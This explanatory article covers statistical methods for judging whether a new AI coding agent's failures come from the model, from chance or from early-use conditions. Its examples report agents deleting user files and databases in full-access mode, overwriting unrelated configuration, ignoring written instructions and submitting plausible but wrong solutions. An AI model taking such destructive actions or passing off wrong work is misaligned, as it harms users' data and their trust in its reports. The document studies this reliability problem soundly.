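# Telling a new AI model's own failures from chance and early-use conditions

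## Three explanations for failures after a model's release

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by running commands and using tools, often on someone's own computer. Developers use agents to write code, move files, set up servers and clean up old projects, and an agent that can do this can also delete the wrong folder. Reports of such damage often appear within days of a new model's release. The damage may come from a defect in the model, bad luck, or the unusual circumstances in which people first try a new model, and a single report rarely contains enough information to tell which.

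In a hypothetical case, a developer has worked with one model for months without serious trouble. On Monday she switches to its newly released successor. On Tuesday the new model overwrites a configuration file unrelated to its task, and on Wednesday it deletes a folder of test data.

She can explain the two incidents in three ways. The new model may be worse, damaging files more often than the old one would have on the same work. The incidents may also be due to chance, since both models damage files now and then, and two of these rare events happened to fall in one week. Or she may be seeing a deployment-period effect, a change in the failure rate caused by conditions early in a rollout. Perhaps she gave the new model jobs she had been putting off, granted it wider permissions, installed new software along with it, or used it while the company's servers were overloaded.

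| Explanation | Next month with the new model | Other users | A return to the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Failures continue at a raised rate on similar work | Others with similar work and settings also see more failures than before | Failures fall, even on the same jobs |
| Chance | Failures drop back to their usual low rate | Most see no change; a few have an equally bad week | No different from staying |
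| Deployment-period effect | Failures decline as work and conditions settle | Others see a rise in their own early days, then a decline | The old model fails as often if it meets the same jobs and conditions |

Going back to the old model to see whether the trouble stops separates the three explanations only if the old model gets the same kind of work under the same conditions. Suppose she goes back the following Monday and has a quiet month. A worse new model would explain that, but chance would too, because a quiet month usually follows an unlucky week whatever one does. A deployment-period effect would also explain it, because by then she has finished the unusual jobs. Complaints from other users in the first week have a similar weakness, since those users are in their first week too.

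Software engineers face this difficulty in testing. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that when an agent fails, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a defect, random sampling, the environment, or some interaction of these.

### What can vary

A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that training produces. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. According to *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model proposes an action, while the harness controls what input the model receives and which proposals are executed, feeds the results back, and handles retries and stopping. People who say "the model" usually mean both parts. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI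 agents* that a test of an agent tests the harness and model together.

"Setup" here means the harness with its settings and permissions, the user's machine, and the servers that run the model. Any of these can change while the weights stay the same, and a release often changes several on the same day.

A failure mode is a recurring kind of failure that people can describe and recognise, such as deleting files outside the task. Counting failures fairly also requires knowing the exposure, which is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened, measured in sessions, tasks or hours. Two failures in ten sessions is a much higher rate than two in a thousand. The workload mix, meaning the share of each kind of task in the model's work, matters too, because some tasks offer fewer chances for a given failure. For example, a model has few chances to destroy a database in a hundred sessions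 of correcting typos.

### Why the same model acts differently on the same task

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software normally draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model bases each token on the text before it, so a small early difference can lead to a different plan.

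Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between repeated runs. They tested three models on 500 programming tasks, using two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Although nothing was deliberately changed between repeats, the share of tasks solved differed between the best and worst of the ten runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For one pairing of model and harness at its normal temperature, two runs typically first differed at the fifth token.

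Setting the temperature to zero should make the software pick the most likely token every time, but it only delayed the point at which runs diverged. Rounding, parallel processing and the way servers batch requests still produce small differences. In one example, two runs on a task from the web framework Django matched for 93 tokens. From the 94th, one run described a plan to search for a piece of code and the other a plan to check the source. The first looked in only one file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

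These runs measured task success. Destructive failures are much rarer, but they also vary by chance between runs. With the same weights and request, an agent can delete a folder on one run and leave it alone on the next.

Results also vary with the conditions a model runs in. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous instructions, tool errors, timeouts and network delays among the causes. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the computing resources available to the agent. Going from the tightest limits to none raised the success rate by 6 percentage points and reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5%. The engineers also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because traffic slowed the servers, though they did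 not measure this formally. If so, heavier traffic in the week of a launch might have a larger effect.

### Expected failures

All of this fits into one identity. For any period of use,

$$\text{expected failures} = \sum_{k} n_k \times p(m, k, s)$$

where *n* is the number of sessions spent on tasks of kind *k*, and *p* is the probability that a session of that kind ends in a failure, given model version *m* and setup *s*. In words: take each kind of task, multiply its sessions by its failure probability, and add up the results. The probability has to depend on the task because tasks differ so much. Anthropic makes the same point about success, which might be 90% on one task and 50% on another for the same agent.

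Suppose the developer runs 30 sessions in three days. Ordinarily, 28 are routine edits, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, and two are clean-up jobs, each with a 20 in 1,000 chance. The expected number of failures is 0.028 + 0.040 = 0.068. The table changes one thing at a time, and all figures are illustrative.

| What changed | Term affected | Expected failures in three days |
|---|---|---|
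| Nothing (chance) | None | 0.068 |
| New model triples every failure probability | *p*, through *m* | 0.204 |
| 12 clean-up jobs instead of two, still 30 sessions | *n* | 0.258 |
| Wider permissions double every probability | *p*, through *s* | 0.136 |
| All three changes together | *n* and *p* | 1.548 |

Under the chance explanation, no term changes. The expected count stays at 0.068, and the actual count happens to be far higher. A significance test measures how unlikely that would be. A worse model raises *p* through *m*. Deployment-period effects act through the workload or the setup. In this illustration, adding ten clean-up jobs raises the expected number of failures more than making the model three times as failure-prone.

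These causes can act together. With all three changes, the expected count is about 1.5, so two failures in three days are unsurprising and have no single cause.

### The first days on a machine

When people install a new model, they may give it work they would not ordinarily give an agent, such as a migration the old model couldn't complete, a disk that needs clearing, or an ambitious test of what the new model can do. If this work is also riskier, the model's early failures will overstate its ordinary failure rate.

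The relevant measure is time on the machine, which is how long a given model has been in use on a given computer, rather than time since public release. Someone who installs a model three months after launch still goes through the first days of use, but the overloaded servers of launch week are long past.

In terms of the identity, the hypothesis is that risky kinds of task make up a larger share of sessions early on than later, while the failure probability for a given kind of task and setup does not depend on how long the model has been installed. With the table's figures, an analyst who compared the new model's 12 clean-up jobs in 30 sessions with the old model's two would expect a rate ratio (one model's failures per unit of exposure divided by the other's) of 0.258/0.068, or about 3.8, even though the two models are equally reliable on every kind of task.

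This hypothesis needs testing, and either part could be wrong. Cautious users may start a new model on a toy project and watch every step, in which case early failures would understate the ordinary rate. Unusual jobs may be no more dangerous than routine ones. If the hypothesis is right, the overall failure rate should fall the longer a model has been on a machine, but the rate within each kind of task should stay roughly level. An old model installed on a new computer should also fail more often at first if its users treat it like a new model.

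A more capable model may also attract harder and riskier work permanently, not only in its first days. Failures would then stay high after the first month, as the model-version explanation predicts, even though the new model is no worse than the old one on any given task. A persistently high failure rate is therefore not enough to show that the new model is worse.

### When model and setup act together

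A model-specific failure is a failure mode that occurs more often with one model version than with another under the same tasks and conditions. Such a failure may still need a particular setup to appear.

Suppose that neither the old nor the new model ever deletes files outside the task when it works in a sandbox, a walled-off area of the computer. In full-access mode, where an agent can run commands without a sandbox or approval for each step, the old model does so in 2 of every 1,000 clean-up sessions and the new one in 12. Going back to the old model would prevent ten of the twelve failures, and turning on the sandbox would prevent all twelve. The percentages prevented by each change add up to more than 100% because most of the failures need both the new model and the open permissions, so there is no right answer to whether the model or the setup caused them. OpenAI's account of real deletions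 also involves both. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (The Indian Express, 2026) covered the user complaints. *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* (The Decoder) reports that the company then described a mistake by the model in full-access mode with no sandbox.

Such interactions are easy to find in experiments that test several models with each of several harnesses. On one set of 45 programming tasks, Zhang and colleagues saw the ranking of two models reverse when the harness changed, so results from either harness alone don't establish a general difference between the models. With the harness Codex CLI, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview succeeded in 36% of attempts and MiniMax M3 in 31%. With OpenCode, DeepSeek succeeded in 32% and MiniMax in 63%.

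The same team looked at a narrower failure, in which the reasoning of the model Kimi K2.7 contained a plan to act but its response contained neither an action nor visible text. This happened in 40.5% of attempts with the harness Pi CLI, in 6.75% with Codex CLI, and never with OpenCode or DeepAgents. Someone who had used Kimi only through Pi CLI could easily attribute the failure to the model alone. The audit covered only Kimi, so it doesn't show whether other models would fail in the same way with Pi CLI.

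Whether a model's habit causes a failure can depend on how much memory is available. Anthropic describes a statistics task on which some models began by installing a large collection of software packages, an approach that worked under generous memory limits and crashed under tight ones. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed little memory.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in test scores into parts for the model, the harness, their interaction, and differences between repeated runs. The interaction is what remains of a model-harness pair's average score after accounting for how well that model and that harness do in general. The kind of task also matters. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares 66 configurations on three sets of tasks, reports that the best harness for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changed between sets, while the same harness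 was best for Kimi on all three. This is why *p* in the identity carries all three labels, and why a failure rate measured in one setup may not hold in another.

### What turns on the answer

The developer can go back to the old version, tighten permissions, repair the harness, or wait for more data. Going back helps if the old model is less likely to fail on the work she now does. If the failures came from chance or an unusual week, she gives up the new model's abilities for nothing, and a month with few failures may then persuade her that going back was the right choice.

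A failure caused by the harness will recur when the user switches models. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models through three harnesses on 50 tasks. With the OpenHands-SDK harness, both models sometimes submitted a plausible but wrong solution. One model did so in 6 runs and the other in 8, but neither did so with the other two harnesses. The study is small, but it shows how a recurring failure can look like a trait of the model to someone who has only used one harness.

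Waiting for more incidents before blaming a new model is more reasonable than it may seem during a bad week. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a comparison in which one agent configuration led another by 0.300 points on a single task. After three runs of each, the lead on that task was exactly zero, because it had come from one unusually low score. But rerunning a test takes only a little computing time, while waiting for a third incident on a working machine could result in the loss of a database.

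Permissions are different because she can tighten them before she knows the cause. A sandbox limits the damage whether the cause is a worse model, bad luck or a reckless job in the first week. It also makes the model less convenient to use and changes the setup, so she will learn little from a month without failures about how the new model would have behaved without the sandbox.

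## What a handful of failures can show

Suppose the developer leaves the permissions alone and completes 300 sessions with the new model without a failure. The true failure rate could still be close to 1%. If each session had a 1% chance of failure, she would complete 300 without one about 5% of the time, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. Higher rates make such a record even less likely, and statisticians conventionally treat those rates as implausible. For *n* sessions without a failure, the highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*. This shortcut, the rule of three, comes from solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

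Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of operations without a death or complication. They state it for series of more than 30 cases. Drug-safety specialists also apply it to subgroups of patients, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A developer can do the same with kinds of task. If only 40 of her 300 sessions were clean-up jobs, a failure rate of up to 7.5% on those jobs remains plausible.

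The rates that matter for deleted files are usually far below 1%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 sessions without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this point about very small failure probabilities to work on software testing from 1993. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, had the same problem with a model they had trained further to write a secure password-style comparison. In 2,000 runs each, the original and the retrained model typically produced no insecure code. By the rule of three, either could still have had a failure rate of up to 0.15%, so these results could not show whether the extra training had helped. It had helped, but showing this by direct counting took a few hundred thousand runs.

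### Counts and exposure

A company with records from many users is in a better position. For example, if the old model deleted files outside the task in 2 of 20,000 sessions and the new model did so in 5 of 10,000, the rates are 0.1 and 0.5 failures per 1,000 sessions, a rate ratio of 5.

To see how far chance could move such counts, analysts usually start from the Poisson model, which applies when failures happen independently at a constant average rate. If λ is the rate per session and *t* the number of sessions, the probability of exactly *n* failures is

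$$P(N = n) = \frac{e^{-\lambda t}(\lambda t)^n}{n!}$$

If the true failure rate is 0.5 per 1,000 sessions, the expected number of failures in 10,000 sessions is 5. The actual number would fall between 2 and 9 about 93% of the time, so a company could easily record twice as many failures in one month as in the next with the same model and the same work.

For a single user the swings are much wider. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which tracks interruptions to the virtual machines it rents out. Across the whole service there were about 10 interruptions per 100 machine-years. At that rate, a single physical computer running ten virtual machines for ten days would average about 0.03 interruptions. Engineers would see none 97 times out of 100 and measure a rate of zero. The other three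 times they would see one interruption and measure a rate of 365 per 100 machine-years, more than thirty times the true average. A developer who judges a model by her own two weeks of use is relying on a similarly unreliable rate.

### Comparing two models

The old model's failure rate is uncertain because it comes from only two failures in 20,000 sessions, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.36 per 1,000. At the upper end of that range, five failures in the new model's 10,000 sessions would be unremarkable. Treating the old model's observed rate of 0.1 per 1,000 as exact overstates the evidence that the new model is worse. At that rate, one failure would be expected in 10,000 sessions, and the Poisson probability of five or more is only 0.4%.

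Pandey and colleagues use a test that works without knowing the true rate. It takes the total of seven failures as given and considers how they divide between the models. If both models fail equally often, each failure has a one-in-three chance of belonging to the new model, which had a third of the sessions. The expected number is then 7/3, or about 2.3. The count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in seven tosses of a coin that lands heads a third of the time. The probability of five or more is

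$$P(X \ge 5) = \frac{\binom{7}{5}\,2^2 + \binom{7}{6}\,2 + 1}{3^7} = \frac{84 + 14 + 1}{2187} = \frac{99}{2187} \approx 0.045$$

If the two models were equally reliable, the failures would therefore split at least this unfavourably for the new one about 4.5% of the time. That is slightly below the usual 5% threshold, and one failure more or fewer can put the result on either side of it.

| Failures with the new model (10,000 sessions) | Failures with the old model (20,000 sessions) | Probability of a division this unfavourable if the rates are equal |
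|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.21 |

If one user of the old model lost a file and never reported it, the result is no longer significant. Public reports are also a problem because nobody knows how many sessions they were drawn from.

The same binomial distribution gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 52 for the rate ratio, so the new model's failure rate could be anywhere from slightly lower than the old one's to dozens of times higher. The interval includes 1, even though the test's result of 4.5% is below 5%, because the interval allows for error in both directions, while the test counts only results in which the new model does worse.

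Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, give a real example with more failures. They had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and counted a run as failed if the agent broke the task's data rules or delivered a program that crashed in scoring. The larger of two models failed in 12 of 156 runs and the smaller in 6, but a similar test gave a probability of 0.22, which is too high to call the larger model less reliable.

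### Watching for many kinds of failure

People who try a new model notice anything that goes wrong. If a company tracks ten independent failure modes, and two equally reliable models have a 4.5% chance of producing a striking result on each, the chance of at least one striking result is

$$1 - (1 - 0.045)^{10} \approx 0.37$$

A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of failure modes, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005. With seven failures in total, six from the new model would not meet the new threshold (the probability is 0.007), so all seven would have to come from it. Holm's correction is a little less strict because it applies the divided threshold only to the smallest probability and relaxes it step by step for the others.

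Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared how much three agents gained when their model changed. In one experiment Hermes gained more than OpenCode, and the 95% interval for the difference just excluded zero. Correcting for the three comparisons with Holm's method raised the p-value to 0.095, so the difference was no longer significant.

These corrections work only if someone knows how many comparisons were made. A user who investigates folder deletion because a model deleted his folder has picked that failure out of everything that might have caught his attention, and he can't count those possibilities. He can use the incident to decide what to look for, then test his suspicion on sessions that didn't prompt it.

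### From a result to a probability

The 4.5% is the probability of the data if the models are equally reliable, not the probability that they are equally reliable. The second probability also depends on how likely a difference seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule combines that prior judgment with the data by multiplying the prior odds (the odds before seeing the data) by the likelihood ratio (the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another).

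Suppose an analyst compares a fivefold failure rate with an equal one. Under a fivefold rate, each failure has a 5/7 chance of belonging to the new model, because 10,000 sessions at five times the risk count for as much as 50,000 ordinary ones, against 20,000 for the old model. The likelihood ratio for five failures and two is

$$\frac{(5/7)^5\,(2/7)^2}{(1/3)^5\,(2/3)^2} \approx 8.3$$

If she had put the odds of a fivefold increase at 1 to 10 before the release, the seven failures raise them to 8.3 to 10, which moves the probability from about 9% to about 45%. If she had started with even odds, the probability would now be 89%, and if she had started with odds of 1 to 100, it would be 8%. Two people who started with different odds can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to switch back after seeing the same seven failures.

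Even the likelihood ratio of 8.3 somewhat overstates the evidence, because it assumes a fivefold rate, which fits these counts best. Compared with an equal rate, a twofold rate has a likelihood ratio of 4.3 and a tenfold rate 6.1. If the analyst divides her prior equally among twofold, fivefold and tenfold increases, her posterior is 38%.

The same method shows that one person's good experience is weak evidence of a low failure rate. At the old model's measured rate, a user has a 97% chance of completing 300 sessions without a failure. At five times that rate, the chance is still 86%, so most users could truthfully say at either rate that the model had never deleted anything of theirs.

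Even a failure rate that is certainly higher could still come from riskier jobs or wider permissions.

### Failures that come in groups

The calculations so far assume that sessions are independent, but sessions from one user or machine are often alike. A user who works in full-access mode with a carelessly written clean-up script brings the same hazard to every session. Fifty sessions from that user provide less information about the model than one session from each of fifty people.

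Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which such grouping increases the variance of an estimate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard formula,

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the average number of sessions per user and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that lies between users. If ρ is 0, sessions from the same user are no more alike than any others. If it is 1, they all turn out the same way, and fifty sessions are worth one. With *m* = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The new model's 10,000 sessions are then worth about 1,700 independent ones. Margins of error grow with the square root of the design effect, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so here they are about 2.4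 times as wide.

A correlation of 0.1 is realistic for ordinary agent behaviour. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found values of 0.155, 0.082 and 0.153 on three measures for sessions in the same code repository. Deletions are rarer, and their correlation could be quite different. *Who Gets Named* (2026) asked four language models each of 120 questions five times. The 2,400 answers had a design effect of 5.90, so they carried about as much information as 407 independent answers.

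What analysts count also matters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses an Anthropic safety test in which Claude 2 gave a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts. That implies a rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so outsiders cannot work out the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience. Similarly, "five failures" with an agent could mean five unrelated accidents or one faulty script that ran five times.

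Suppose three of the new model's five deletions happened on one machine, where the same script pointed the agent at the wrong folder each time. Those three count as one incident, which leaves three incidents against two, and the probability in the test rises from 0.045 to 0.21. The same problem arises at Azure when a physical computer fails and takes down all its virtual machines. Pandey and colleagues show that if every breakdown causes the same number of interruptions, their test separates good software from bad as well as it would if each caused only one. However, the nominal 5% threshold no longer gives a 5% false alarm rate, so engineers have to recalibrate it.

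Grouping can also help, as it did in *Who Gets Named*. Every model answered every question, so the analysts could compare models within each question, removing the differences between questions. Applying the design effect to that comparison would have corrected it in the wrong direction. If each user in the company's records had worked with both models, comparing the models within each user would help in a similar way.

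### When counting starts and stops

Many tallies begin because something went wrong. A developer loses a folder, suspects the new model and starts a record, beginning with that loss. Her record would include that failure whatever the model's true failure rate. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and she records 30 sessions, including the one that alarmed her, she will measure a rate of at least 33 in 1,000.

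She can avoid the bias by counting from a date unrelated to any failure, such as the day she installed the model, or by counting only sessions after the incident that worried her. If the company started looking because of one of its five deletions, leaving that one out gives four against two and raises the probability from 0.045 to 0.10.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka mention a related bias in their own results. They used the widest gaps in their data to illustrate how many runs a comparison needs, and choosing gaps that way makes them look larger than they probably are. Jarmak similarly warns about inspecting several runs and then choosing the best to represent an agent.

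Testing repeatedly as failures come in also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose two models are equally reliable, the new one has a third of the sessions, and an analyst repeats the binomial test after every failure, planning to announce a problem as soon as the probability drops below 5%. She could raise the alarm after only three failures, if all three came from the new model. By the seventh failure, the chance that she has raised a false alarm is 7.8%, compared with 4.5% if she had tested only once, at the seventh. By the eleventh it is nearly 10%, and it keeps rising. People do this informally when they check a complaints thread each morning to see whether the evidence is convincing yet. An analyst can avoid the problem by fixing the stopping point in advance, or by using a sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold at each check to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

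### How much ordinary results vary

Deletions are too rare for most people to measure, but anyone with a budget can rerun an ordinary task many times. The programmer Dan Luu did this after colleagues recommended "caveman mode", an add-on that makes a model write very tersely and supposedly saves money (*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, 2026). Two of the three tasks were to speed up code in WebAssembly, a format that runs in web browsers. The third was to write a program that plays the card game Lost Cities, taking at most 10 milliseconds per move.

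On the first speed-up task, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting, the first two runs of each version cost an average of $12.45 with caveman mode and $40.38 without it. That 69% saving fits the add-on's advertising. After 50 runs, the averages were $17.97 and $24.21, a saving of 26%. The difference was real, but the first two runs greatly exaggerated it, mainly because one run without caveman mode cost about $58.

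The quality of the results also varied between identical runs. Luu measured how much faster the code became, with 1.0 meaning no change. Identical runs of GPT-5.5 on this task had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.075. Among all the GPT models and settings he tested, the best averaged 1.055 and the worst 0.986, a gap of 0.069, which is smaller than that standard deviation. If results for both settings are roughly bell-shaped with this same spread, a single run of the worst setting beats a single run of the best about a quarter of the time.

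Luu spent about 15 seconds writing each task and advises against reading much into the rankings, which changed from task to task. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the first speed-up task, at a much lower cost, while GPT-5.5 was substantially better at Lost Cities. When GPT-5.5 came out, Luu saw people say that it was better than its predecessor, worse, cheaper and more expensive, and his three tasks contained support for each claim. He compares judging a model by one good result to a gambler's superstition.

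Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's larger experiment supports the same conclusion. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on the flight-delay task, and the typical spread within a pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst averages. When they compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent did better in 28% to 44% of cases. Distinguishing two agents on the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Switching to a larger model clearly improved the results across all the runs, but if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would still have done better 28% of the time.

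An agent's average score can be steady while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) tested one agent configuration five times, and the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But the agent passed 16 of the 32 test scenarios in some runs and failed them in others. A user who repeatedly tries one of those 16 will find the agent erratic, even though users whose work resembles the 15 it always passed will see no problem.

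Some recent benchmarks report their uncertainty. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on web applications that change over time, ran each closed model three times and warns that gaps of about 0.01 between models do not establish a ranking. It adds that a standard deviation from three runs is only a rough estimate.

### Lucky starts and bad weeks

Because single results vary so much, an unusually good or bad one tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it could make a model seem to get worse in the weeks after its release even if it hasn't changed.

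Suppose developers are used to a model that succeeds at some kind of programming task 80% of the time, and its successor succeeds 90% of the time. Most people's first attempt with the new model works, so it seems to them that it always works, and some of them post about how good it is. After ten more tasks, 65% of those whose first attempt succeeded will have seen at least one failure. They can easily conclude that the company has quietly made the model worse, although it is still better than the one they had before. These figures are illustrative. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved programming tasks in 34.4% of attempts, but its chance of solving the same task five times in a row averaged only 15.5%. So when this agent solved a task on the first attempt, it had a 45% chance of solving it on all of the next four.

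Bad luck reverses in the same way. If 1,000 users each average 0.1 failures a month, about 95 of them will have at least one failure in a given month, and those 95 will average slightly more than one each. The next month, the same 95 will average 0.1, a drop of about 90%, whether they went back to the old model, rewrote their instructions or did nothing. In reality, some users have a higher risk than others and are more likely to be among the 95, so the drop will be smaller.

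Luu had an experience like this with agents that ignored his written instructions, perhaps once every few days of an agent's work. On a friend's suggestion, he added a note telling the agents to reread the instructions whenever the harness had condensed a long conversation. The problem then occurred about once in 100 agent-days, and later the note no longer seemed necessary. Luu says he may have been unlucky for a while before he added it, or the AI companies may have since built in the same fix. Regression to the mean alone would not usually produce such a large drop, but his figures are rough, and he doesn't describe comparing these agents with others that worked without the note over the same period.

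## How a model's first days on a machine differ from later use

Failures tend to fall after a bad week even when the work stays the same. According to the first-days hypothesis, early failures also fade because the work and the machine change. People give a newly installed model unusual jobs and instructions written for its predecessor, and they run it on computers where nobody yet knows what an agent might break.

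### Saved jobs, stress tests and old prompts

The jobs people save for a new model are often ones the old model couldn't do. Suppose a developer gave the old model 100 jobs and it finished 90. She gives the other ten to the new model, which finishes six. The new model's recorded failure rate is now 40% and the old one's is 10%, even though the new model did six jobs the old one couldn't. This distortion ends when she runs out of leftover jobs, which could take an afternoon or several weeks. Some of these jobs may also be dangerous, such as a database migration that puts data at risk if it is left half-finished, but failing at others, such as puzzles, only wastes time.

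Some users test a new model's limits by giving it a whole project instead of one function, or by starting several agents at once. The failures they find are real, but most of these sessions would not have happened in ordinary use. Automated tests can produce many such failures. *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post-Release Versions of Software* (Li, Kivett and colleagues, 2011) reports that Microsoft's Windows reliability team found some machines with early versions of Windows running automated tests and generating large numbers of failures in a short time. The team excluded the 1% of machines with the most failures before calculating an average.

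People who install a model on its first day probably also use agents more than most. Counting failures per user would therefore make launch week look alarming. Counting them per session would avoid this, unless the heavy users also do riskier work. This effect depends on how recently the model was released, whereas the effect of saved jobs depends on how long the model has been on the machine.

Prompts written for an old model can also cause failures in a new one. Suppose a developer's old model kept leaving temporary files behind, so she added a line to its standing instructions telling it to delete everything it no longer needs. A more thorough successor might follow the same line and delete folders she wanted to keep. The failure comes from the new model and the old instruction together, and it stops when she edits the line. This is plausible, but none of the studies discussed below measures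 how often it happens.

### Hazards already on the machine

A computer can contain things that do no harm until an agent comes across them. A settings file that everyone assumes is for testing may hold credentials for a company's live database. A folder called "temp" may be a link to the only copy of someone's photographs. The people who use the machine know to leave them alone, or have never had a reason to touch them.

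Suppose that 5% of machines hold one hazard of this kind, that an agent triggers it with probability 0.2 in each session, and that the user removes it after the first failure. The hazard survives each session with probability 0.8, so the failure rate in session *j* is

$$0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{\,j-1}$$

For 10,000 machines, these illustrative figures give the following.

| Session | Machines that still hold the hazard | Failures in that session | Failure rate |
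|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 400 | 80 | 0.80% |
| 5 | 205 | 41 | 0.41% |
| 10 | 67 | 13 | 0.13% |
| 20 | 7 | 1.4 | 0.01% |

Across all machines, the failure rate falls by 87% between the first session and the tenth with no change in the model. On a machine with a hazard, the rate stays at 20% per session until the hazard goes off, then drops to zero. After nine sessions without a failure, the probability that a user's computer holds a hazard falls from 5% to 0.7%.

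In practice the rate would not fall to zero, because people keep adding files, credentials and links. If they create one new hazard in every 2,000 sessions, the failure rate eventually levels off at about 1 in 2,000, because agents are then triggering hazards as fast as people create them. The rate might not fall at all if users leave hazards in place after a failure. For example, a user who restores a lost folder from a backup but doesn't remove the misleading link will face the same hazard in the next session.

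A nearly identical curve could arise without anyone removing a hazard. If every user gave up on the agent after a first failure, the failure rate among those still using it in session ten would be 0.14%, because most people with hazardous machines would have left. An analyst who looks only at active users can't tell whether machines became safer or the users who had failures quit.

Most people who install a new model have already used an older agent on the same computer, and that agent has set off some of the hazards. After 20 sessions with the old agent, only about 6 of the 10,000 machines still hold one of the original hazards. If the new model sets off the same kinds of hazard as the old one, it will fail in about 1 in 8,700 first sessions on machines with this history. But the new model may set off different kinds, such as a link that the old model always checked before deleting. If 5%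 of machines hold a hazard of that sort, with the same 0.2 chance of setting it off, the new model will fail in 1 in 100 first sessions, because the old agent left all of those hazards in place. A first-session failure on a used machine therefore favours different hazards over the same ones by 87 to 1. On a new computer the same failure would favour neither, because both give a rate of 1 in 100.

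A first-session failure on a well-used machine is therefore strong evidence that the new model is doing something the old one did not, but much weaker evidence that the new model is worse. Over 20 sessions with the old model, the user had found and cleared that model's own hazards. Had she started with the new model and then moved to the old one, the old one would now be failing 87 times as often as the new one. Nearly everyone moves from old to new, which is the order that favors the old model. A company could check for this by comparing the two models on new computers, or by looking at people who moved from new to old.

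The difference may also come from how she used the new model. If she had it work in a folder the old agent never entered, or gave it permissions the old agent never had, it could run into hazards the old agent had not yet exposed, just as it could on a new computer. To rule this out, she would need a record of where the old agent had worked.

### Failures after installing ordinary software

Long before agents existed, software companies noticed that customers have fewer failures over time, even if nobody fixes the product. Jalote and Murphy (2004), in *Reliability Growth in Software Products*, give two reasons. Customers learn which commands and situations cause trouble and avoid them or work around them. They also discover and make other changes to the computer that the new product needs, such as updating drivers.

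To measure the effect, they assumed that a copy of a product has a failure rate of

$$\lambda(i) = \lambda_0\,\alpha^{i} + \lambda_f$$

in the month that begins *i* months after purchase. Here λ<sub>f</sub> is the steady rate that remains in the long run, λ<sub>0</sub> is the extra rate at the start, and α is the fraction of the extra rate that survives each month. The hazard example above has the same form, with 0.8 as the fraction that survives each session and new hazards supplying the steady rate.

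Jalote and Murphy fitted this formula to sales and support records for three products. They had 11 months of figures for product A, a programming environment. The other two were more complex and took more setting up, especially product C. The table gives failure rates per copy per month.

| | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in the first month of ownership | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.244 |
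| Steady rate | 0.008 | 0.0066 | 0.067 |
| First month divided by steady rate | 6.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Extra rate left after one month | 40% | 24% | 10% |

A customer's failure rate was several times higher in the first month than in later ones, and most of the extra failures were gone within two or three months. An average over all customers hides this decline because new people keep buying the product. In the fourth month after release, product A's average failure rate was still about three times the steady rate. A newly released AI model is an extreme case, since its launch-week average covers only users in their first week.

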